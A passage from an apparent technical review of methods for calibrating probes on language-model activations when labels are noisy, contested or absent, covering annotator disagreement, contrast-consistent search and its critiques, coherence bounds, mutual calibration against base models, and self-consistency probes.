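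Shared mistakes are hard to detect because the probe's output matches the labels. Finding them takes test cases where the truth differs from the annotators' likely answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues this for probes that might be tracking either the truth or an answer prescribed to the model. Mallen and colleagues did this with their two personas by measuring AUROC only on examples where Alice and Bob disagreed, so that 1 meant complete agreement with Alice's correct answers and 0 meant complete agreement with Bob's errors. Well-documented misconceptions could serve the same purpose for human labels. If a probe scores "Bats are blind" as high as ordinary facts, its errors overlap with the annotators' and the correction isn't safe. But this only catches mistakes that someone has already discovered. Christiano and colleagues suggest also collecting labels from people likely to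 make different mistakes, together with a small amount of extremely careful data.

### When there is no single right answer

Annotators also disagree about statements such as "A hot dog is a sandwich", though it is less clear that any of them are mistaken. Researchers usually treat the majority label as the truth. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes good probabilities look poorly calibrated.

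Suppose that 60% of annotators accept each of 100 statements, and a probe matches them by giving each statement a probability of 0.6. The majority label is "true" for all 100, so the observed frequency is 1 and the probe's calibration error is 0.4. To get an error of zero, the probe would have to return 1 for every statement, which would hide the disagreement among annotators.

Baan and colleagues found the same effect in ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An "oracle" whose predictions were the exact shares of people who chose each answer had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority labels. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the oracle.

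One proposal is to compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes one item at a time. For a statement with two possible answers, its main measure is the absolute difference between the probability of "true" and the share of annotators who say "true". Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items matched the votes almost exactly.

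This measure requires many annotators per item. If the true share is 60%, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.22 with five annotators and 0.05 with 100. With one annotator, the measure becomes the absolute difference between a probability and a single label, which rewards exaggerated probabilities.

### Calibrating to the spread of judgement

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the annotators' votes to fit maps that rescale a model's confidence. The goal is for a confidence of 0.7 in an answer to mean that a randomly chosen annotator would give that answer 70% of the time.

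They first show how the usual calibration methods fail when fitted to majority labels. In an artificial dataset with three groups of points, annotators agree completely about two of the groups and split 70 to 30 on the third. Temperature scaling on the majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised the ECE against individual annotators' answers from 0.063 to 0.096. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the classifier more confident about the disputed points when it should have become less confident.

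Their main remedies keep the rescaling maps but fit them to different labels. One fits the temperature to the share of annotators who chose each answer. Another uses one randomly chosen annotator's answer for each item. Dirichlet-Soft also uses the vote shares but fits a more flexible map, which recombines the scores of all the possible answers. When only the majority labels remain, a smoothing method moves part of each label's weight to the other answers. The amount it moves is based on the average probability the classifier gives to answers other than the majority one.

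The table shows the ECE measured against labels drawn at random from each item's annotators. CIFAR-10H consists of small photographs with about 51 human labels each. The annotators for the two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, were simulated from rates of agreement between doctors.

| Dataset and classifier | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, vote shares | Temperature, one random annotator | Dirichlet-Soft | Temperature, smoothed majority labels |
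|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.051 |

Across all eight combinations of dataset and classifier, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the ECE by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling on majority labels. A more flexible map fitted to the majority labels did not help and was usually slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the choice of labels mattered more than the choice of map.

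Using a single random annotator per item works because the temperature is one number fitted to thousands of items, even though one answer reveals almost nothing about how people would divide on that item. If 60% of people accept each of 1,000 statements, one random annotator per statement gives about 600 "true" labels, while majority votes give 1,000. Anyone collecting labels for contested statements should therefore keep the individual answers. Voting can be useful for factual questions. If three annotators each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

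Smoothing is less dependable because it assumes the classifier's uncertainty reflects human disagreement. With another classifier on ISIC 2019, it lowered the ECE only from 0.170 to 0.155, whereas using the vote shares lowered it to 0.071. Smoothing also softens the labels, which is the wrong correction for random error.

A good average fit doesn't show how people would divide on a particular item. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) note in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* that most language datasets have only three to five annotations per item, too few for a model to learn that division well. Their system separately estimates how the crowd would answer and abstains when the model's probabilities are far from that estimate. It outperformed existing abstention methods on the ChaosNLI task and roughly matched them on hate speech.

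These experiments all used the outputs of ordinary classifiers, but the rescaling methods need only scores and annotations, so they would work the same way on a probe.

### Opinion and fact

A 60–40 split among annotators does not show whether a statement is contested or merely difficult. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical framework for separating annotation errors from real differences in judgement, and for assessing whether a task more plausibly has one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator. Asking the same people again would help identify careless slips, which people tend not to repeat, but it would not distinguish a stable misconception from a stable and legitimate difference of opinion. Labels for whether a model lied can contain both errors and differences in judgement, because annotators may misread what the model did and may also mean different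 things by "lie".

Calibrating to the share of people who agree with a statement suits questions of wording and taste. If a probe gives "This story is frightening" a score of 0.6 and 60% of readers agree, no further fact could make the score wrong. The researcher has to specify which readers, because a probe calibrated for horror fans would be miscalibrated for young children.

Where a fact exists, the same procedure measures annotators' opinions about it. If 70% of annotators think that bats are blind, a probe that matches them returns 0.7 for a false statement. The problem is less obvious with the skin images. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement between dermatologists as uncertainty inherent in the task, but a biopsy can usually show whether a lesion is malignant. Of the lesions that 70% of dermatologists call malignant, 50% or 95% could actually be malignant. A patient would want to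 know that proportion rather than how many dermatologists agreed, and only biopsy results could establish it.

"Keynesian economics is broadly correct" mixes the two kinds of question, because economists can disagree about what "broadly correct" means as well as about how economies work. If 60% of economists accept the statement, a probe output of 0.6 matches that share, but it is not the probability that the statement is true, and it need not match the language model's own credence. A probe trained on such votes may act like the reporter in the diamond example that predicts what a human would conclude, which would be the right reporter for a question of taste.

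## The view that logical consistency can replace labels

Correcting for bad labels still requires labels, but checking logical consistency does not. Exactly one of a statement and its exact negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1 whichever it is. Researchers have used this rule both to train probes and to test existing ones, though it is more dependable as a test.

### Contrast-consistent search

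Burns and colleagues call their training method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It starts with a collection of yes/no questions and no answers. The researcher then

1. writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No";
2. runs both versions through the language model and saves the activations at the last token;
3. normalises the activations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" versions from each "No" version;
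4. trains a linear probe that gives the "Yes" version a score p⁺ and the "No" version a score p⁻, so as to minimise the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

To answer a new question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5.

The first term of the loss is zero if the two scores add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term alone by returning 0.5 for everything, so the second term requires one of the two scores to be close to 0. Normalisation prevents a probe from getting a loss of zero just by giving 1 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "No".

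Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% with the cut-off set so that half of the answers went each way. Logistic regression, which used labels, reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt for the probes (a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points) than for the models' answers (6.1).

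In another test, the researchers put a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS may have found knowledge that the model's answers no longer reflected. However, a list of correct answers affected the models similarly, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

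All of these figures measure accuracy. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probe's probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

### Why the loss does not produce calibrated probabilities

The table shows the loss for several pairs of scores.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
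| 0.7 and 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Among consistent pairs, the loss falls as the scores become more extreme, whatever the facts are. In the running example, correcting the scores from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 would make the loss nine times as large. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe that returns 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its loss by returning 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of the language model's own credences. They conclude that CCS could at best show which statements a model accepts, not how strongly it accepts them. The loss is not a proper scoring rule, and replacing it with one would require labels.

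When a probe is unsure, consistent answers do not minimise the loss. If p⁺ is 0.7, the loss is lowest when p⁻ is 0.15, although consistency requires 0.3. If the probe cannot tell the two versions apart, returning 0.4 for both gives a lower loss than returning 0.5.

Exchanging the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that gets every answer wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Someone has to decide which scores mean "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, a choice that requires the test labels. Under this method no probe can score below 50%, and a probe that outputs random answers to 400 questions would average about 52%.

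One proposed way to find a probe's direction, meaning which of its two groups is the "true" one, uses no labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true should be false. The group in which the probe puts that combined claim is then the "false" group. This depends on the model handling combined claims correctly. Using a few labels would be simpler. If a probe is right 71% of the time, 25 labelled questions are enough to find its direction with about 99% reliability.

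### Other features are just as consistent

CCS rests on the idea that few features in a language model other than truth obey the rule for negations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can obey it. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and let a probe return h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version. Its loss is

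(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's final answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. It therefore has a perfect loss and reports only whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem covers probes whose scores are not exactly 0 or 1. Take any trained probe and any other list of yes/no answers to the same questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace each of the probe's scores p with 1 − p. The altered probe gives the answers on the list and has the same loss as before. (The proof uses a symmetrical version of the loss, which removes the pull towards low scores.)

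These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe cannot express every feature, and training tends to find whichever feature stands out most in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They randomly added "Banana" to the end of half of their prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the other half. With Chinchilla-70B, the accuracy of CCS at judging the reviews fell to about 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

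A more realistic version inserted the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They may not have represented it as an opinion, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the last word of the prompt matched the word after "Alice thinks it is". In another experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the question being asked, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given.

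Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without adding anything to the text. They trained CCS probes on plain sentences and their negations, using LLaMA 30B. The probes had a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In the model's last layer, the probes' scores averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, although about half of each group were true. Even after normalisation, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation.

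The consistency term also seems to contribute little when CCS does work. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that ignores consistency and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more questions than their accuracies alone would explain. Most of CCS's success probably comes from pairing the questions and normalising the activations.

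### Two repairs

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how a probe can pick up "Banana" and "Shed" even though both versions of a question end with the same word. Suppose that, along one direction, the activation of the "positive" version exceeds that of the "negative" version by 3 in "Banana" prompts and by 1 in "Shed" prompts. Normalisation subtracts the average difference of 2, which leaves +1 for every "Banana" prompt and −1 for every "Shed" prompt, so the word now separates the pairs as a true or false answer would.

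They fix this by normalising each group of prompts separately. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out the difference between the true and the false version, and cluster the averages automatically. Subtracting each cluster's own averages removes the 3 from one group and the 1 from the other, so the probe can't learn anything from the word. The table shows the resulting accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews.

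| Method | Random words | Random words, separate groups | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | – | 0.85 | – |

The repair recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the probe remains less accurate than one trained with labels. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion was less of a distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the company experiment on three other models.

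CCS was also affected by a character introduced in the prompt, and separate normalisation did not change this. When the prompt described a careful "Professor Smith" who avoids common myths, CCS was right 76% of the time on a set of tricky claims. Without him, it was right 66% of the time, or 65% with separate normalisation. A fictional professor should not affect a probe that detects the model's own knowledge. Laurito and colleagues say their method cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

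Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to remain however many consistency rules are added, because the beliefs of a simulated character can be consistent too. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't add up to 1, just as they do for "true". Burns had argued in 2022, before either critique appeared, that a model probably represents only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, since representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Even with a short list, researchers would need outside information, such as questions on which most people are wrong and the answer is known, to tell "true" from "what most people believe".

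The other repair removes the pressure on a probe to call every statement true or false. *Does It Know?* adds an "uncertain" class to CCS, so a probe trained without labels can sort statements into true, false and uncertain. Discarding the uncertain statements made the remaining answers more accurate across a range of models and tasks. However, sorting statements into three classes does not give the probability that a statement is true. A probe that is right on 80% of the statements it calls true is useful, but measuring that accuracy requires labels.

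### What inconsistency proves

Inconsistency can show that a probe is wrong without anyone knowing the facts. Suppose that a probe's scores average 0.7 on a set of statements and 0.5 on their negations. Let f be the unknown share of the statements that are true, so that 1 − f of the negations are true. The average errors on the two sets are

0.7 − f and 0.5 − (1 − f) = f − 0.5

The two errors add up to 0.2 for every value of f, so at least one of them must be 0.1 or more. The probe does best when f is 0.6, which makes both errors 0.1. In general, if the averages are a and b, the error on at least one of the sets is at least |a + b − 1| / 2. The expected calibration error on a set is at least as large as this error for any choice of bins, so it is also at least 0.1 on one of the two sets.

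This works only if the negations are exact. If a sentence is about an invented city, or is as vague as "France is hexagonal", it may be that neither the sentence nor its negation is clearly true.

The bound uses averages, and inconsistency in individual pairs proves less. In the next example, every pair of scores is inconsistent by 0.2, but the errors have opposite signs in the two halves of the collection.

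| | Score | Share true | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, first half | 0.7 | 70% | 0.6 |
| Their negations | 0.5 | 30% | 0.4 |
| Statements, second half | 0.3 | 30% | 0.4 |
| Their negations | 0.5 | 70% | 0.6 |

This probe is perfectly calibrated. Of the sentences it scores at 0.7, 70% are true, as are 30% of those it scores at 0.3 and half of those it scores at 0.5.

The last column applies a correction described in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024). The paper measures incoherence as the distance from a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set, and the consistency term of CCS is a special case of this measure. If a statement gets 0.7 and its negation gets 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Predd and colleagues proved that moving to the nearest coherent set improves a proper score whatever the facts are, if the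 measure of distance matches the score. Here the correction lowers the sum of the two Brier penalties from 0.34 to 0.32 if the statement is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. This guaranteed improvement requires no labels, and the averaging step of CCS makes the same correction.

The correction nevertheless makes the probe in the table less well calibrated. Sentences with a corrected score of 0.6 are true 70% of the time, so the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.1. The Brier score still falls, from 0.23 to 0.22, because the corrected scores separate true sentences from false ones better. Coherence can therefore improve a probe's Brier score while worsening its calibration, and a few labels would be needed to correct the 0.6 to 0.7.

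Perfect consistency does not confirm calibration either, since the overconfident probe's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1 for every pair. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in a model's stated confidence. They compared the model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, given the answer to the first. The full question is at least as hard, so confidence on it should not be higher. The model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of the questions, compared with 31% when they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed.

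The stated confidence looked more consistent because it was almost always close to 1. It was much worse calibrated, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.778 on a separate set of factual questions, compared with 0.251 for the sampled answers. Some of the 31% is probably chance, since 16 answers give only a rough estimate of confidence. The stated confidence failed a different test because the model gave high confidence to several competing answers to the same question, and the total exceeded 1 by about 5 on average. A probe that passes one consistency test should therefore be checked with others.

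Inconsistency also means something different for the belief target. If a probe returns 0.7 and 0.5 for a statement and its negation, it has missed the truth target on that pair, but the model's credences might be 0.7 and 0.5. Matta and colleagues observe that when measured confidence breaks the rules of probability, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the measurement doesn't reflect them, or both. They try to separate these explanations by rewording the question. If the measured confidence stays the same but still breaks the rules, they attribute the fault to the model.

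Some researchers would hesitate to call incoherent probabilities beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a prerequisite for reading a model's outputs as probabilities, partly because betting on incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. For example, someone who pays 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a statement is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false, always loses 20 cents. Herrmann and Levinstein also make coherence one of their four criteria for a belief. In practice, departures from coherence may be small, as Dies and colleagues found for supervised probes on 12 models.

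### Statements with a known chance

We can work out the right probability for some statements even when nobody knows whether they are true. No available evidence favours an even or an odd number of stars in the Milky Way, so the probability of "even" should be 0.5. The probability that an unseen fair coin has landed heads should also be 0.5, and the probability that two unseen fair dice add up to seven should be 1/6.

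Such statements can expose errors that consistency checks miss. A probe that gives 0.9 to "the number of stars is even" and 0.1 to "the number of stars is odd" is consistent, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a probe that returns 0.5. Given many unrelated statements of this kind, a researcher can compute the reliability term without labels, because about half of the statements at every score will be true in the long run. The term is therefore the average of (p − 0.5)².

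CCS is badly suited to these statements because, among consistent pairs, its loss is highest when both scores are 0.5. Hess and Levine, by contrast, count a 50% probability for a coin toss as a coherent belief, and they separate the measure of incoherence from the pressure to be decisive. A researcher could keep the consistency term for all pairs and drop the confidence term for statements known to have a 50% chance of being true.

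Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A probe that always returns 0.5 passes every test with coins and stars, so the collection should also include chances such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. One test could describe an urn with 70 red and 30 blue balls and check the probe's score for "the next ball will be red". But a probe could do well on this test by detecting the number 70 in the prompt, without measuring how certain the model is about anything else. A correct 0.5 for the number of stars also doesn't show that a score of 0.7 for a disputed claim in economics is right.

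A failure can also come from the language model instead of the probe. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* describes problems in which a model chooses between two options with different numerical values. The behaviour of gpt-4o-mini depended strongly on which option came first. It followed one pattern for "white" and "purple" and a very different one when the order was reversed. A probe that reproduced this bias would not track the truth, but it might still correctly measure what the model believes.

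Researchers can also test a probe on events that happened after the model's training ended. *Does It Know?* includes a dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles, from which researchers can select events that a given model cannot have read about. A probe that gives extreme scores to these events is probably overconfident. The right probability is 0.5 for a coin flip, but it can differ for these events because a well-informed reader can often guess that a falsified fact is unlikely. Researchers need the recorded answers to find out how often such guesses are right.

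## The view that a trusted reference can replace labels

A consistency test compares a probe's probabilities with each other. Researchers can also compare them with those of a reference, a second predictor they already have reason to trust. The reference may use much less information than the probe. For example, someone who knows only that it rains on a fifth of days in a city can give a calibrated forecast of 0.2 every day. If more detailed forecasts for the same days average 0.4, they can't also be calibrated.

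### Mutual calibration

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem in *Calibration without Ground Truth*. They assume that the primary predictor is strong but miscalibrated, and that the reference is weaker but calibrated. A researcher runs both on the same unlabelled questions and records how often each pair of probabilities occurs. The two predictors are mutually calibrated if both would be calibrated under the same possible set of answers. Checking this requires no labels, because such a set only has to exist and need not match the true answers.

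In their example, the predictors estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The primary predictor gives 0.1 for half of the cases and 0.7 for the rest, while the reference always gives 0.5. Half of the investments must double if the reference is calibrated, but only 40% if the primary predictor is. No set of outcomes satisfies both conditions, so the predictors are not mutually calibrated, and anyone who trusts the reference must conclude that the primary predictor is miscalibrated.

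The conflict would also let an outsider make money. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if an investment doubles, and each predictor will buy or sell tickets at a price equal to its probability. The outsider buys from the primary predictor at 10 or 70 cents and sells to the reference at 50 cents. The outsider gains 40 cents on half the tickets and loses 20 cents on the others, for an average profit of 10 cents whatever happens to the investments. Kong and colleagues prove that such a profit is possible exactly when mutual calibration fails.

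The main theorem concerns maps that change the primary predictor's probabilities. If the two predictors are not mutually calibrated, there is a map that lowers the expected penalty under a chosen proper score by at least a fixed amount for every set of answers under which the reference is calibrated. If they are mutually calibrated, no map is guaranteed to help, because some possible set of answers makes the primary predictor already calibrated, and a strictly proper score then penalises any change. This applies the earlier argument about two worlds with the same data to a pair of predictors.

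### The projection

The map comes from finding the smallest change that removes the conflict. In the example, let a and b be the shares of investments that double in the two halves. The reference is calibrated only if a and b average 0.5, so a + b = 1. Among all pairs that satisfy this equation, the closest to 0.1 and 0.7 is 0.2 and 0.8. Replacing the old values with these lowers the average squared error by

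½[(0.1 − a)² + (0.7 − b)²] − ½[(0.2 − a)² + (0.8 − b)²]
= 0.1(a + b) − 0.09
= 0.01

The improvement is the same for every a and b consistent with the reference. In more complicated cases it can vary but never falls below the guaranteed amount. The proof generalises Pythagoras's theorem. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point in the set brings you closer to every point in the set, including the unknown true one.

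The guarantee allows very poor calibration. Suppose the investments double 45% of the time in one half and 55% in the other. The new values of 0.2 and 0.8 are then each wrong by 0.25. The correction lowers the reliability term only from 0.0725 to 0.0625 and leaves the expected calibration error at 0.25. The corrected predictor has a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 that the reference gets by always predicting 0.5.

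In the running example, a reference that always outputs 0.5 would not help. The probe's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 also average 0.5, so the probe and the reference are mutually calibrated, and the projection leaves the probe's overconfidence unchanged.

A more informative reference could reveal the probe's overconfidence. Suppose that a calibrated reference gives 0.7 to 50 of the 100 statements and 0.3 to the other 50, and that the probe gives 0.9 to 45 statements from the first group and five from the second. Because the reference is calibrated, 35 statements in the first group are true and 15 in the second. At most 40 of the 50 statements that the probe scores at 0.9 can then be true, 35 from the first group and all five from the second. A calibrated score of 0.9 would require 45, so the projection moves the probe's scores to 0.8 and 0.2. If the right values are 0.7 and 0.3, this removes half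 of the error. But if the probe had given 0.9 to only 40 statements from the first group and to ten from the second, 45 of those 50 could have been true, and the projection would have changed nothing.

### How well the projection works

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of language models with about 8 billion parameters. In each family, the reference was the base model, trained only to predict text. The primary predictor was the post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate but overconfident.

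Both models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. They rounded the confidences to the nearest 0.01, counted the pairs on a set of unlabelled questions and computed the projection, which took a few seconds. They then applied the resulting map to new questions without running the base model again. The table shows the ECE on two of the three benchmarks.

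| Benchmark and model | Base model | Post-trained model | After projection | After projection, uninformative reference | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| MMLU-Redux, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| MMLU-Redux, Ministral-3 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
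| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.191 | 0.047 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral-3 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.111 |

Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the projection reduced the ECE by 45% to 87% and hardly changed accuracy. Temperature scaling, which used labels for all the calibration questions, had a lower ECE than the projection in six of the nine.

Some of the improvement depends on how one bins the questions. For Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux, the ECE after projection is 0.035 with ten bins of equal width, but about 0.07 with bins that hold equal numbers of questions. Changing the rounding step from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the ECE to 0.099 for Qwen3 on this benchmark but lowered it to 0.051 for LLaMA-3.1. Without labels, a researcher could not tell which step was better for each model.

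Kong and colleagues used the models' output probabilities in these experiments, not probes on their activations. A probe could serve as the primary predictor, because the method needs only pairs of probabilities.

### Base models as references

Other researchers have used base models as references without a guarantee. The simplest way is to choose a temperature that makes the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's as closely as possible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this fails even if the base model is perfectly calibrated, because the two models sometimes give different answers.

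Suppose the base model and the post-trained model give different answers to 20% of questions. On those questions, the base model is right 30% of the time and has a confidence of 0.3, while the post-trained model is right 60% of the time. The base model's confidence is accurate for its own answers, but copying it to the post-trained model's answers would make that model underconfident by 0.3 there, which adds 0.06 to its ECE.

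Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced the average ECE across the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with labels reached 0.098, but it had only about 27 labelled questions per subject. The reference can come from another company. Using Google's Gemma-3-12B as the reference reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

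The method assumes that a temperature fitted on questions where the models agree also suits the questions where they disagree, which are probably harder. In Kong and colleagues' comparison, the method worsened Ministral-3's Brier score on CommonsenseQA from 0.205 to 0.210.

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map to predict the base model's activations from the post-trained model's final-layer activations for the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the predicted activations into token probabilities, and the confidence is their average over the answer. The training needs no labels, because its targets are the base model's activations. In a slower version, the base model itself reads the question and answer and computes the token probabilities.

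The table shows the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of questions.

| Question set | Model's own probabilities | Linear map | Base model reads the answer | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
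| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

The reference helped on every set, but on three of them it left errors of about 0.2 or more. The base model did little better when it read the answers itself, so the linear map is not the main problem. The base model's confidence in these answers was badly calibrated. Someone with a new set of unlabelled questions could not tell whether it was more like TriviaQA or SQuAD.

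Base models may be especially poor references for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured how much confidence the base versions of five Qwen3 models had in the post-trained versions' answers. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.34 and 0.51, so the base models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, and often worse. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is too unlike the text a base model was trained on. Kong and colleagues also let their post-trained models reason before answering, but their references still worked, probably because each base model reported confidence in its own answer rather than in the post-trained model's.

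### Calibrating to a model's agreement with itself

Zollo and colleagues replace the correct answer with the model's own answer on another attempt. An answer's self-consistency is the probability that a new attempt at the same question produces the same answer. Their method trains a linear probe to predict it:

1. The model answers each unlabelled question at least twice, and the researcher records whether the answers agree.
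2. A logistic regression learns to predict agreement from the activations at the last token of one response.
3. On separate questions, isotonic regression rescales the probe's scores to match the observed frequency of agreement.
4. For a new question, the model answers once and the probe supplies the confidence.

Two answers per question are too few to measure self-consistency on a single question, but they are enough to estimate the average over many questions with similar probe scores. If the two answers agree on 80 of 100 such questions, the average is about 0.8. For the same reason, one random annotator per item was enough to fit a temperature.

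Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error, measured against self-consistency, shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, even if the probe is poor. They acknowledge that the bound is loose for the few hundred questions they used. A poor probe can still be badly wrong about individual answers, and the guarantee does not cover correctness. At any stated confidence, the calibration error for correctness can be as large as the error for self-consistency plus the gap between self-consistency and accuracy.

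That gap depends on the subject. The researchers tested nine reasoning models on mathematics problems and six of them on general questions too. On mathematics, the probe's average ECE was 0.045, close to the 0.038 of a version trained with correctness labels. On the general questions, it was 0.123, compared with 0.064 for the version trained with labels. Estimating self-consistency directly from 100 further attempts gave an ECE of 0.144 on the general questions. Better estimates of agreement would therefore not have closed the gap, because the models were often consistently wrong.

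A model with an implanted belief that cakes bake at 450°F might give that answer on every attempt. A probe calibrated to self-consistency should then return nearly 1 for a false answer, and further attempts by the same model would not reveal the mistake.

### Synthetic cases and known distributions

A reference can also be a set of artificial cases whose order is known. *Align Before You Combine* (2026) combines scoring systems that rate things such as houses or tumours on different scales. It chooses a few ordered levels for each relevant feature, builds every combination of levels and runs each scoring system on these cases. To put the systems on one scale, it subtracts each system's average score on the artificial cases and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. It then averages the standardised scores across systems.

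This approach assumes that raising any feature always moves the quantity of interest in the same direction. On three datasets, the combined score predicted the real outcomes better than a plain average of the raw scores. On house prices, it did slightly worse than the simpler method of standardising with the real, unlabelled data.

The result is a position on a scale, not a probability. A researcher could build a similar set for a probe, with statements whose evidence ranges from very weak to very strong, and check that the probe's scores rise with the strength of the evidence. But the researcher still couldn't tell from a score 1.2 standard deviations above the average whether statements with that score are true 70% or 95% of the time.

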